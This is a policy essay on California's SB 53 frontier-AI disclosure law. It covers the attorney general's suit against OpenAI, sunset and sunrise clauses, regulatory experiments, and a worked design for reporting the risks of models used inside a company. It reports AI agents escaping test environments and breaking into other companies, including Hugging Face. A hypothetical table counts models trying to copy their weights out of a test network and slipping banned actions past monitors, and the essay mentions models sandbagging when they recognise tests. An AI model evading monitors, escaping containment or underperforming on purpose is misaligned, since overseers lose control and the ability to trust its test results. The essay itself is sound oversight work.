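On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. Its front page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. (The unfair competition law also forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state bring in breaches of other statutes.)

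OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, citing the complaint, that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public, about a third. OpenAI may have counted incidents differently for the attorney general and the public, or may still have been investigating some of them.

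The figure also can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran. It is also unclear how serious most of the failures were. Bonta's office says it asked for this kind of detail and did not get it. It says that after it served a subpoena on 30 September, it received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

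These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

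Pusateri has a point. Most of the bad news of 2026 concerns OpenAI, partly because it had the worst public accident and partly because it then published a great deal. A rival with the same problems and weaker monitoring would look safer. If publishing mainly brings lawsuits, other companies may decide to look less hard for problems. The complaint in effect alleges that OpenAI's earlier assurances about careful monitoring were misleading. On that view, the suit punishes vague reassurance rather than candour. Whether other developers see it that way will depend on which statements the court objects to.

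The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Counting only the 80 or so incidents, that comes to about $400,000, although a court could count violations by misleading statement or by customer and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and those demands probably matter more than the penalties.

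### What outsiders can't judge yet

The largest gap is in the confidential filings that companies make to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office has received a lot of usable evidence or almost nothing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly support the law, write that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

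The European filings are no easier to see, so outside researchers can't grade the Model Reports, which have the strictest requirements in force. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, groups like the Midas Project will make most of the judgements about whether companies have followed their frameworks, based on published text.

If the 2027 summary shows no critical safety incidents for 2026, readers will know that either the Hugging Face break-in did not count as one or OpenAI did not report it. A total of one or two would be harder to interpret, because an anonymised count does not show which events the companies reported or how many they decided to leave out.

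## Setting end dates and testing the rule itself

SB 53 has no expiry date, so it will stay in force whether or not its filings prove useful. A legislature can instead add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A sunset clause works much like a penalty default for people who want to keep a rule. They lose the rule if they do nothing, so they have a reason to find out what it has achieved and tell the legislature.

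Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, defends expiry dates for laws and shows that they have a long history. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton liked the limit because it would force legislators to reconsider, in public, whether the country needed an army. Gersen thinks expiry dates suit newly recognised dangers especially well, because legislators know little about such dangers when they first act and the public tends to overestimate a danger that has just been in the news. By the renewal date, legislators should know more and the public should be calmer.

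Gersen's argument about lobbyists bears most directly on disclosure. Companies often know more than legislators and hide what hurts their case. They may need to persuade the legislature only once to get a permanent law, but they have to come back to renew a temporary one, and legislators can then punish a company whose earlier claims turned out to be false. Suppose a law is worth $10 million a year to a company that values each year at 90% of the one before. A permanent law is worth $100 million to the company, while a three-year law is worth $27.1 million, and the other $72.9 million depends on renewal. Exaggerating to win the first vote puts that $72.9 million at risk, provided somebody can catch the exaggeration.

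The example assumes that the company wants the law. A frontier developer might be happy for a disclosure duty to expire, and then the officials and campaigners who want to keep it would have to produce the evidence. Under SB 53, the campaigners can't read the incident reports, so a useful law could lapse because the evidence in its favour is confidential.

One remedy is to give the disclosure duties the same end date as something companies want. The libertarian think tank Cato points out that most major parts of the draft Great American AI Act, including the transparency duties, the audits, the federal testing centre and the override of state laws, would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers want the override and would presumably face the state laws again if everything lapsed, so they would have a reason to help show that the federal system works. This incentive would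 disappear if a later draft made the override permanent and kept the three-year limit only for the disclosure duties.

Cato objects that such an elaborate system shouldn't depend on "volatile political winds" every three years. Three years is also a short time to gather evidence. Audits would begin a year after the bill passed and happen twice a year, so Congress would see about four rounds before the deadline, and fewer if it started work on renewal early.

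### What happens at renewal

Starting in 1976, about half the American states passed laws that would close agencies or cancel regulations unless a periodic review justified them. Enthusiasm faded quickly. Gersen reports that the reviews required a lot of work from agencies and legislative committees for uncertain benefits, and quotes a judgment that they had abolished only trivial regulations.

More recent evidence is slightly more favourable. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that several states kept most of the agencies and statutes they reviewed but changed many of them. A legislature can use the threat of expiry to bargain for changes even if it never intends to let anything expire. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study that linked state reviews of agencies to economic gains, though these varied a good deal between states. Sunsets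 worked best when expiry was a believable threat and renewal was "an active choice, not an automatic habit".

Kysar (2011), writing in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, doubts that expiring laws tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, wants more sunset clauses but describes how they can go wrong. Legislators win over sceptics by promising a proper review, but then the political mood changes or the review leaves out something important, and the temporary law becomes permanent. Vague clauses also leave companies unsure whether a law is worth preparing for. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues, however, that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run.

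Drug user fees are an example of a renewal process that works. Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies for reviewing their drugs, under an authority that expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently through September 2027. If it lapsed, the agency would lose much of the money for its reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions. Before each renewal, the FDA therefore negotiates performance goals with the industry, such as deciding 90% of ordinary applications on time. It reports on those goals every year.

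The FDA's goals for drug reviews are mostly about speed, which is what the companies paying the user fees want. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. A sunset date brings out the evidence that interests the parties negotiating the renewal. If developers and officials negotiated the renewal of an AI disclosure law in the same way, Congress might learn much about the cost of filing but little about whether the filings revealed anything.

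The six-month reward for testing drugs in children had a better design. Congress set it to expire at the start of 2002 and ordered the FDA to report on its effects a year earlier. The agency reported favourably in 2001, and Congress renewed the reward and eventually made it permanent. An AI statute could easily copy this by naming who must report, what they must measure and a deadline well before the renewal vote.

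Useful laws can also lapse for reasons unrelated to their merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share evidence of hacking with one another and the government, had a ten-year limit. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of warning signs shared through the government's main automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Congress had good reason to ask why. Instead, the law expired on 30 September 2025, after a Senate committee chairman tied its renewal to a separate quarrel with the federal cybersecurity agency, and as a budget dispute shut down the government. Congress revived it six weeks later in a stopgap spending law, then extended it to 30 September 2026. The draft Great American AI Act, announced in June 2026, would extend it to 2035.

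In a law meant to catch AI accidents, a six-week gap could be very harmful. A drafter can avoid this by setting an end date for an exemption instead of for the duty itself. Suppose a statute kept the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk out of public view for three years, after which new summaries would be public unless the legislature renewed the exemption. The duty would continue even if legislators did nothing, and developers who wanted the exemption renewed would have to explain what harm publication would do. The statute should include the exemption's end date from the start, so that companies can't say they were promised permanent secrecy.

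### Trying a rule on some companies and not others

Even a careful review can't easily show what would have happened without the rule. In *Randomizing Law* (2011), Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argued that governments should find out by assigning different rules to people or companies at random, as medical researchers assign treatments. If pollution falls after a new law, the cause may be a recession, but a recession would affect the randomly assigned groups alike.

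The SEC has done something close to this twice. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. From 1938, American rules restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. In 2005 the SEC suspended these limits for about 1,000 of the 3,000 largest stocks. It ranked the stocks on each exchange by trading volume and chose every third one, which is nearly as good as choosing at random.

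Short selling rose slightly in the chosen stocks, and researchers found little sign of harm to prices. The SEC abolished the limits for all stocks in July 2007. The financial crisis followed, and many people blamed short sellers for making it worse. In 2010 the SEC brought back a milder restriction, which applies once a share has fallen 10% in a day. The experiment measured the old rule's effect in a fairly calm market, but legislators mostly care about how such a rule works in a panic. An experiment with AI safety rules would have the same limitation, since a few quiet quarters can't show what a rule does in an emergency.

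The tick-size pilot tested the theory that small companies suffer because their shares trade in one-cent steps. Wider steps might make trading the shares more profitable, so brokers would give them more attention. For two years from October 2016, the SEC had exchanges use five-cent steps for about 1,200 small companies, in three groups with progressively stricter rules, and kept a similar number at one cent for comparison. More orders queued at each price in the test groups, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so people making small trades paid more. The SEC let the pilot expire, and the shares went back to one-cent steps.

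This was a good result for the method, because a plausible idea failed before it became permanent. But Albuquerque, Song and Yao estimated that share prices fell by about 2% to 3% among the test companies that the wider steps affected most.

### Experimenting on half a dozen companies

The SEC had thousands of stocks to work with, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If officials randomly chose three of six developers to follow a new rule, there would be only 20 possible groups of three. Luck alone would make the chosen three do better than all the others, the clearest possible result, one time in 20. The companies also watch one another, so a habit the rule created at one might soon spread to the rest. And legislators who think a rule might prevent a disaster won't want to exempt half the industry from it.

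Officials can randomise things that are more numerous than companies, such as which test results they recheck or which reports they inspect in full. They can also compare two versions of a form. For example, one form might ask for a description of internal-use risk, while another has fixed fields for numbers. Officials draw lots to decide which three developers use the first form in spring, and every developer switches to the other form in autumn. Readers who don't know which company wrote which report then count the statements that pass the swap test for boilerplate.

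Because each developer fills in both forms, one unusually candid company can't distort the comparison. Chance alone would lead all six to do better on the form with numbers only one time in 64. The experiment would understate the effect somewhat, since a company that has collected figures for one form may reuse them in the other. It would also measure only the quality of the reports, not whether they prevent accidents.

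Staggered start dates suit duties that need scarce staff, such as audits. Officials could choose two developers by lot to begin in January, two in July and two the following January, and compare those already under audit with those still waiting. Every developer ends up with the same duty, which answers most complaints about fairness. The delay would be hard to defend for urgent duties, such as reporting the theft of a model.

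Regulatory sandboxes are the experiments governments use most readily with new technology. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) defines them as regimes that temporarily waive or modify rules for a limited number of participants, or give those participants tailored guidance. An AI regulator could let a developer skip the narrative parts of its framework for a year if it gave officials the raw logs of its tests. But companies usually ask to join a sandbox, and those confident of their record are the most likely to ask, so good results from volunteers are weak evidence about other companies. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) recommends borrowing methods from field experiments to make the design of such schemes more transparent and objective. At a minimum, a regulator should announce in advance what result would end the waiver.

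Before-and-after comparison is by far the cheapest method, and legislatures will probably use it. It requires a record from before the change and the same questions afterwards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lost that continuity when it changed its questions in 2025.

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require incident reports on much shorter deadlines than California's. A company that has already reported to New York has little reason to delay its report to California, so California may start to receive reports sooner without changing its law. California officials could test this by comparing the time between discovery and report in 2026 and 2027. They could also check how often the early reports turn out to be wrong. The comparison requires a record of when each company discovered its incident, and there may be too few incidents for a firm conclusion.

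### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Legislatures can also delay a rule's start. Ranchordás (2015) suggests that regulators who can't predict how a technology will develop should consider "sunrise clauses", which set out rules in advance but bring them into force later, giving companies time to adjust. Frazier would require the regulator to show that it can enforce a law before the law takes effect. Regulators can fall behind, as California's privacy agency did when it missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court then delayed their enforcement. Frazier's requirement is sensible, but opponents could keep the law from taking effect by refusing to fund the regulator.

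In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law could begin to apply only once AI had made compliance cheap. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, but they agree that AI agents will soon do much of the compliance work, such as running standard tests, compiling transparency reports and filing incident notices.

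Their sample clause is for a law against exporting certain models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the models it covered. The tool would have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, though all these numbers are illustrative. Unlike compute and revenue thresholds, which exempt small companies, this trigger would limit the cost for every company.

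O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that such a law might start too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to detect them, and that the trigger would be hard to measure. For example, to be 95% confident that a tool meets the 1% condition, meaning it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see no misses. Nobody has that many, so the law would never start unless officials accepted weaker proof.

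The trigger also gives developers little reason to hurry in building compliance tools. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to create a market for these tools, which may well attract outside firms. But the developers know most about testing their own models, and they would be free of the duty until an adequate tool existed. In the terms Karkkainen's environmental law cases supply, the default rewards delay. A fixed date would reverse this. If the duty began when a cheap tool existed or on 1 January 2029, whichever came first, developers would want the tool ready by that date.

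There is little reason to delay most of SB 53's requirements. Writing up existing results takes little work, and AI can reduce that work further. A delayed start makes more sense for duties that need scarce experts, such as trials in which people with no training try to follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. AI can't remove the expense of human testers or the delay from a rule that makes a company wait six months.

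### Filings or incidents?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Judging by the dates, it seems to have worked quickly. The law took effect in January 2026, on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to draft stronger measures, and on 18 November California published its recommendations for mandatory standards. If the disclosures led to these steps, that would be the best argument yet for starting with a disclosure law.

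The details suggest that accidents were the main reason for the governor's order. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that he was responding to growing public alarm and to cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and attacked other companies. That month a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. The Governor of California's announcement of the November recommendations referred to "dozens of recent incidents". Officials could write that without confidential reports, since OpenAI alone had made 27 incidents public.

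In his order, Newsom also asked how to widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests that the existing duty had not reliably captured them. Several of the proposed remedies predated SB 53. The bill he vetoed in 2024 included both outside audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

The federal government offers a rough comparison with California. It had no disclosure law for frontier AI but faced the same incidents, and on 29 September, eleven days after Newsom's order, the White House announced its accord with developers. The federal accord relied on voluntary promises while California proposed binding rules, a difference that politics probably explains better than filings do. OpenAI also acted after the accidents. In August, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen,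 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

SB 53 may still have helped in ways that outsiders can't see. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential filings, and state officials consulted it when they prepared the November report. Newsom's request for independent verification was also an easier step because the law already requires developers to publish the frameworks to be verified. On the public evidence, though, the incidents drove the change and the disclosure law affected its form.

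California could settle much of this without revealing company secrets. It could publish how many incident reports it had received by 18 September, and how many described something officials had not already learned from the press. It could also start keeping a simple log of each official decision that relied on a filing, so that when legislators next review the law, they could judge it by what officials did with the information.

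The November recommendations go well beyond disclosure. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Gersen's argument applies here because legislators would be granting strong, untried powers soon after a frightening summer. They could give those powers an expiry date and keep the reporting duties permanent, so that there is a record to consult when renewal comes to a vote.

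Officials may also have time to prepare a comparison of the periods before and after new standards begin. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an earlier date. A bill passed by the ordinary route in 2027 would therefore start in January 2028. Two existing laws will help only slowly, because the state has until May 2027 to set criteria for its voluntary auditors and the compulsory registry of AI auditors doesn't begin until 2029. If officials spend 2027 recording how many tests developers run, how long incident reports take and how often outside evaluators disagree with developers, they can compare those figures with ones collected under the new standards.

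## A worked example: reporting the risks of AI models used inside the company

SB 53's duty to provide quarterly summaries of internal-use risk is a good example for working through all of these choices in order, because outsiders can't observe internal use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a proposed reporting standard, that Anthropic's staff had the model Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Inside a company, a model may have access to training systems and security controls that no customer could reach, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters.

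### What "any assessment" means

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "a summary of any assessment" of internal-use risk. On the narrow reading, a company that has made no assessment does not have to submit anything. An analysis by a California Assembly committee supports this reading, since the committee explains that developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

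The broader reading relies on the schedule, since a duty to file every three months makes little sense if a company can go for years without anything to file. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the duty as sending an assessment of any catastrophic risks from internal use. This wording moves "any" from the assessment to the risk, which turns a duty to pass on existing assessments into a duty to investigate the risks.

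The narrow reading fits the statute's words better, and a company's lawyer would choose it. The state's filing page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statutory sentence and adds no guidance for a company that has not made an assessment.

The duty to publish a framework fills only part of this gap, because each company writes its own promises. A company that promises to assess a model "when its capabilities change materially" can decide that nothing material has changed and lawfully file nothing all year. The framework must also cover the review done before a company uses a model "extensively internally", but neither California nor New York defines "extensively" (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

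### Two versions of one duty

The weak version below keeps the substance of the California duty. The strong version makes every design choice differently, and its numbers are starting points for debate.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "A developer shall summarise any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use." | "A developer shall file a return for each frontier model before giving it privileged work, within 14 days of a material change since the last return, and at least every 90 days." |
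| Not filing | "The attorney general may seek a penalty of up to $1 million." | "Without a current return, a developer may not give the model privileged work or release any new model. Each day of breach costs one ten-thousandth of yearly revenue." |
| Questions | "The summary shall describe how the developer manages the risk." | "The developer shall answer each test question with the number of attempts and successes, or with 'not tested'. It may not use an untested model for the work that the question concerns." |
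| Audience | "The agency shall keep summaries confidential." | "The agency shall share the full return with the attorney general and publish the lines marked public after 90 days." |
| Check | None | "The developer shall log every test run and keep records that let an outsider repeat it. The agency shall repeat a random sample." |
| End date | None | "The duty is permanent. The list of questions lapses after two years unless the agency reissues it." |

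"Privileged work" needs a definition, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of one. It covers tasks that shape the developer's own research and systems, such as AI research, writing training data, testing models and maintaining core infrastructure, even if the model is also on sale. Kwon and Casper instead define internal deployment as use exclusively within the company. If a statute used that definition, a developer could avoid the duty by selling the model to one customer.

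The 14-day deadline comes from Delaney and colleagues, who would require a new report whenever a change undermines the company's argument that internal use is safe. The company would decide when that has happened, and Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with this. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. No single change looks material, but by March the model may be much more capable. The strong version therefore measures total change since the last return.

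Kwon and Casper also suggest a mechanical trigger, such as the total computing a company has used to run the model. Companies would find this harder to game, but it may not reflect the risk. It would work well as a backup that requires a report even if the company insists nothing has changed.

A developer must test a model before reporting results, so the rule must allow testing before the first report. But testing can itself cause harm, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The developer should therefore send a one-page notice before testing begins, giving the model's name, its training compute and the start date. It should send one for every model, including those it believes are below the legal threshold. Otherwise, as Kwon and Casper observe of a federal bill, officials can't demand the facts that would show whether the law applies.

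### Registration as a condition of use

The ban on using an unfiled model is a form of registration, which Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, has proposed with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly since 2023. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that a developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country. The developer would disclose each model's size, its training data, the tests it had been given and what the developer knew about its abilities and risks. The model would not have to meet any standard, and only the government would see the information.

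Hadfield would make customers do much of the enforcement. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model is registered, just as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

This works less well for internal use, because there is no customer to check the registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own use should have to check it. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent to a customer is the cloud company that rents it computing power, which could ask for a registration number before running the model. But some developers own their data centres, and officials can't see a model being used inside a company. The strong version therefore also blocks the release of any new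 model, since a release is public. Kwon and Casper include this consequence among their options.

New York has already enacted part of this system, a disclosure statement that large developers must file from January 2027. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* covers developers that "operate" a frontier model in the state, which seems to include internal use. However, the statement doesn't list a company's models. A legislature could turn it into a model register by adding a schedule with one entry for each model.

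Officials should be careful about suspending a registration, since companies also use AI models to monitor other AI models. Switching off a monitoring model could remove a safeguard, so the agency should be able to exempt monitoring from a suspension.

### Turning the questions into counts

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions about internal models in four categories. The right-hand column converts them into figures that someone could check.

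| Category | What Charnock and colleagues would ask | What the strong version counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to those on sale and where its abilities differ; scores on a few public benchmarks; the share of computing that goes to running internal models | Attempts and successes on set tasks, for this model and the previous one |
| Use | What tasks it does; how long it runs without human steering; what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how | Changes made and reviewed; longest unsteered run |
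| Safeguards | What safeguards exist; how the company has stress-tested them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model | Attempts to fool the monitor, and how many worked |
| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; who has access | Alerts, investigations and confirmed cases; people with access to each version |

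They would start with four of these: the behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of training-system changes that a human expert reviews. They chose these items partly because these would burden companies least, and as a result the questions are weak for a compulsory form. Only the last one requires a number. Every company could give the same answer to the question about safeguards, such as "layered monitoring and strict access controls".

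The full list has a gap too. Charnock and colleagues ask for scores and proportions but never for the number of attempts behind them.

### What zero successes can hide

Suppose a company reports that it found no dangerous capability because its model failed a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. If the model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the test has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of missing the capability.

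To find the highest success rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true rate could therefore be as high as 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit, here giving 6%. After 300 clean attempts the limit is about 1%, but after five it is 45%. A company could truthfully write "no dangerous capability found" in all three cases.

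A success rate of 5.8% matters because companies run AI agents many times. In 1,000 attempts, a model with that rate would succeed about 58 times. The calculation assumes that the model performs as well in the test as it would in use. If it detects the test and deliberately underperforms, its real success rate could be much higher. Fifty failures at one task are also weak evidence about how the model would do on a different or easier one.

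### A specimen return

Model K, a hypothetical model, completed 11 of 40 network-intrusion tasks, and its developer promised to delay the release of any model that completed 15. Suppose the developer now also has Model L, which it uses only internally.

| Question | Model K, last return | Model L, this return |
|---|---|---|
| Status | On sale | Not released |
| Computing used in training | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
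| Privileged work | Writing training code | Writing training code, generating training data, grading tests |
| Network-intrusion tasks completed, with refusals removed | 11 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Successful attempts to copy its own weights out of a closed test network | 0 of 50 (true rate up to 5.8%) | 0 of 50 (up to 5.8%) |
| Successful attempts to get a banned action past the monitor | 0 of 50 (up to 5.8%) | 3 of 50 (up to 14.8%) |
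| Changes to training code | 6,000, of which experts reviewed 5,400 | 48,000, of which experts reviewed 19,200 |
| Longest run without human steering | 6 hours | 3 days |
| Monitor alerts | 25; staff investigated 25 and confirmed 0 attempts to evade controls | 310; staff investigated 290 and confirmed 4 |
| Known gaps in testing | Behaviour when the model recognises a test | The same |
| Certified complete by | Named executive | Named executive |

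Model L has exceeded the company's own limit for release, so it can't go on sale. But the company's promise to keep to that limit doesn't stop it from using the model internally, where Model L works for longer without supervision than Model K did. A summary could leave all this out and still truthfully report that the company "continues to apply its framework".

The counts are also more informative than percentages would be. The share of code changes that no expert reviewed rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%, but the number rose 48-fold, from 600 to 28,800. Since Model L can sometimes get past the monitor, the four confirmed attempts may well be an undercount. An official would probably first ask about the 20 alerts that nobody investigated.

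### Readers, checks and expiry

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, but the act's clause on sharing reports doesn't cover the internal-use summaries. It covers only incident reports and reports from employees, and another clause limits access to the summaries to staff who need to know. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act is better because it lets the office pass the summaries to other agencies and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general. The strong version requires this sharing.

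The public part of the report should give the number of code changes and reviews, any confirmed attempts to evade controls, and whether a model has passed the company's own release limit. Delaney and colleagues would put defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex, since such an employee could use the details. They add that a misbehaving AI model might also read what a company publishes. The amount of computing used for internal research should go only to officials, because Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors might speed up if they learned that a rival had increased it greatly.

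Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead officials, because published frameworks create a written record that could later expose them. That seems too optimistic for internal models, since outsiders would first have to find out what really happened. An early version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, had a better safeguard. It would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, but the final law dropped this requirement. Outside checks on internal models are also practical. Charnock and colleagues report that METR examined the strongest internal models of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for a joint risk assessment in early 2026.

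The list of questions should expire because tests become outdated. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks for research and software engineering but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for the results to mean much. The questions on code review and alerts should stay in each new list so that officials can compare answers across years.

### What a hostile lawyer would try

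Counts leave less room for stock text, so a lawyer would look for loopholes in the definitions. The company might claim that engineers do the privileged work and Model L only "assists" them, so the statute should refer to something the company's computers record, such as whether the model has permission to change the training code. A lawyer might also suggest testing in batches and reporting only the best one. If the true success rate is 2%, a company that runs three batches of 50 has a 74% chance of getting at least one with no successes. This is why the strong version requires a log of every run. The company could also choose a task so hard that 10,000 failures would prove nothing, so the agency should set the tasks.

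A form that counted only successes would discourage testing, because a company that looks harder will find more. Printing the highest plausible success rate beside each result helps to correct this. Three successes in 300 attempts leave open a rate of up to 2.6%, which is better than the 5.8% left open by no successes in 50. The payoff example showed that a company must also be worse off for not testing than for reporting a bad result. In the strong version, "not tested" stops the work in question, while a bad score only prompts questions from officials, so a company could file an alarming score and carry on unless the legislature also gives officials the power to stop it.

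The specimen's count of confirmed evasions also lacks a denominator, so the form needs another line for the number of sessions and the number the monitor checked.

Most of the counts would be of little use to an attacker, but three lines would help. A disloyal employee could use the monitor's failure rate to estimate the chance of going undetected, an attacker could use the known gaps in testing to work out where to look for weaknesses, and thieves could use the intrusion score to decide which model is worth stealing. These lines belong in the copy that only officials see, together with a description of the monitor.

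Finally, the lawyer would complain about the cost. Charnock and colleagues give no figures but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company first has to list its internal models. If each return takes four people one month, at $50,000 each, the company would spend $200,000 a return and $800,000 a year, or 0.16% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Running the tests would add fairly little. 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run, the median cost in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network test.

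These costs are also why the penalty has to be large. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, so a company with these costs would save money by never filing. Under the strong version, the smallest covered company would owe $50,000 a day, or $800,000 after 16 days.

The lawyer's best argument would be that waiting a month to use its best model could cost a developer far more than the paperwork. The "not tested" rule reduces that cost by letting a company file on the first day with several tests unfinished, start using the model for work that those tests don't concern, and add each remaining result when its test ends.
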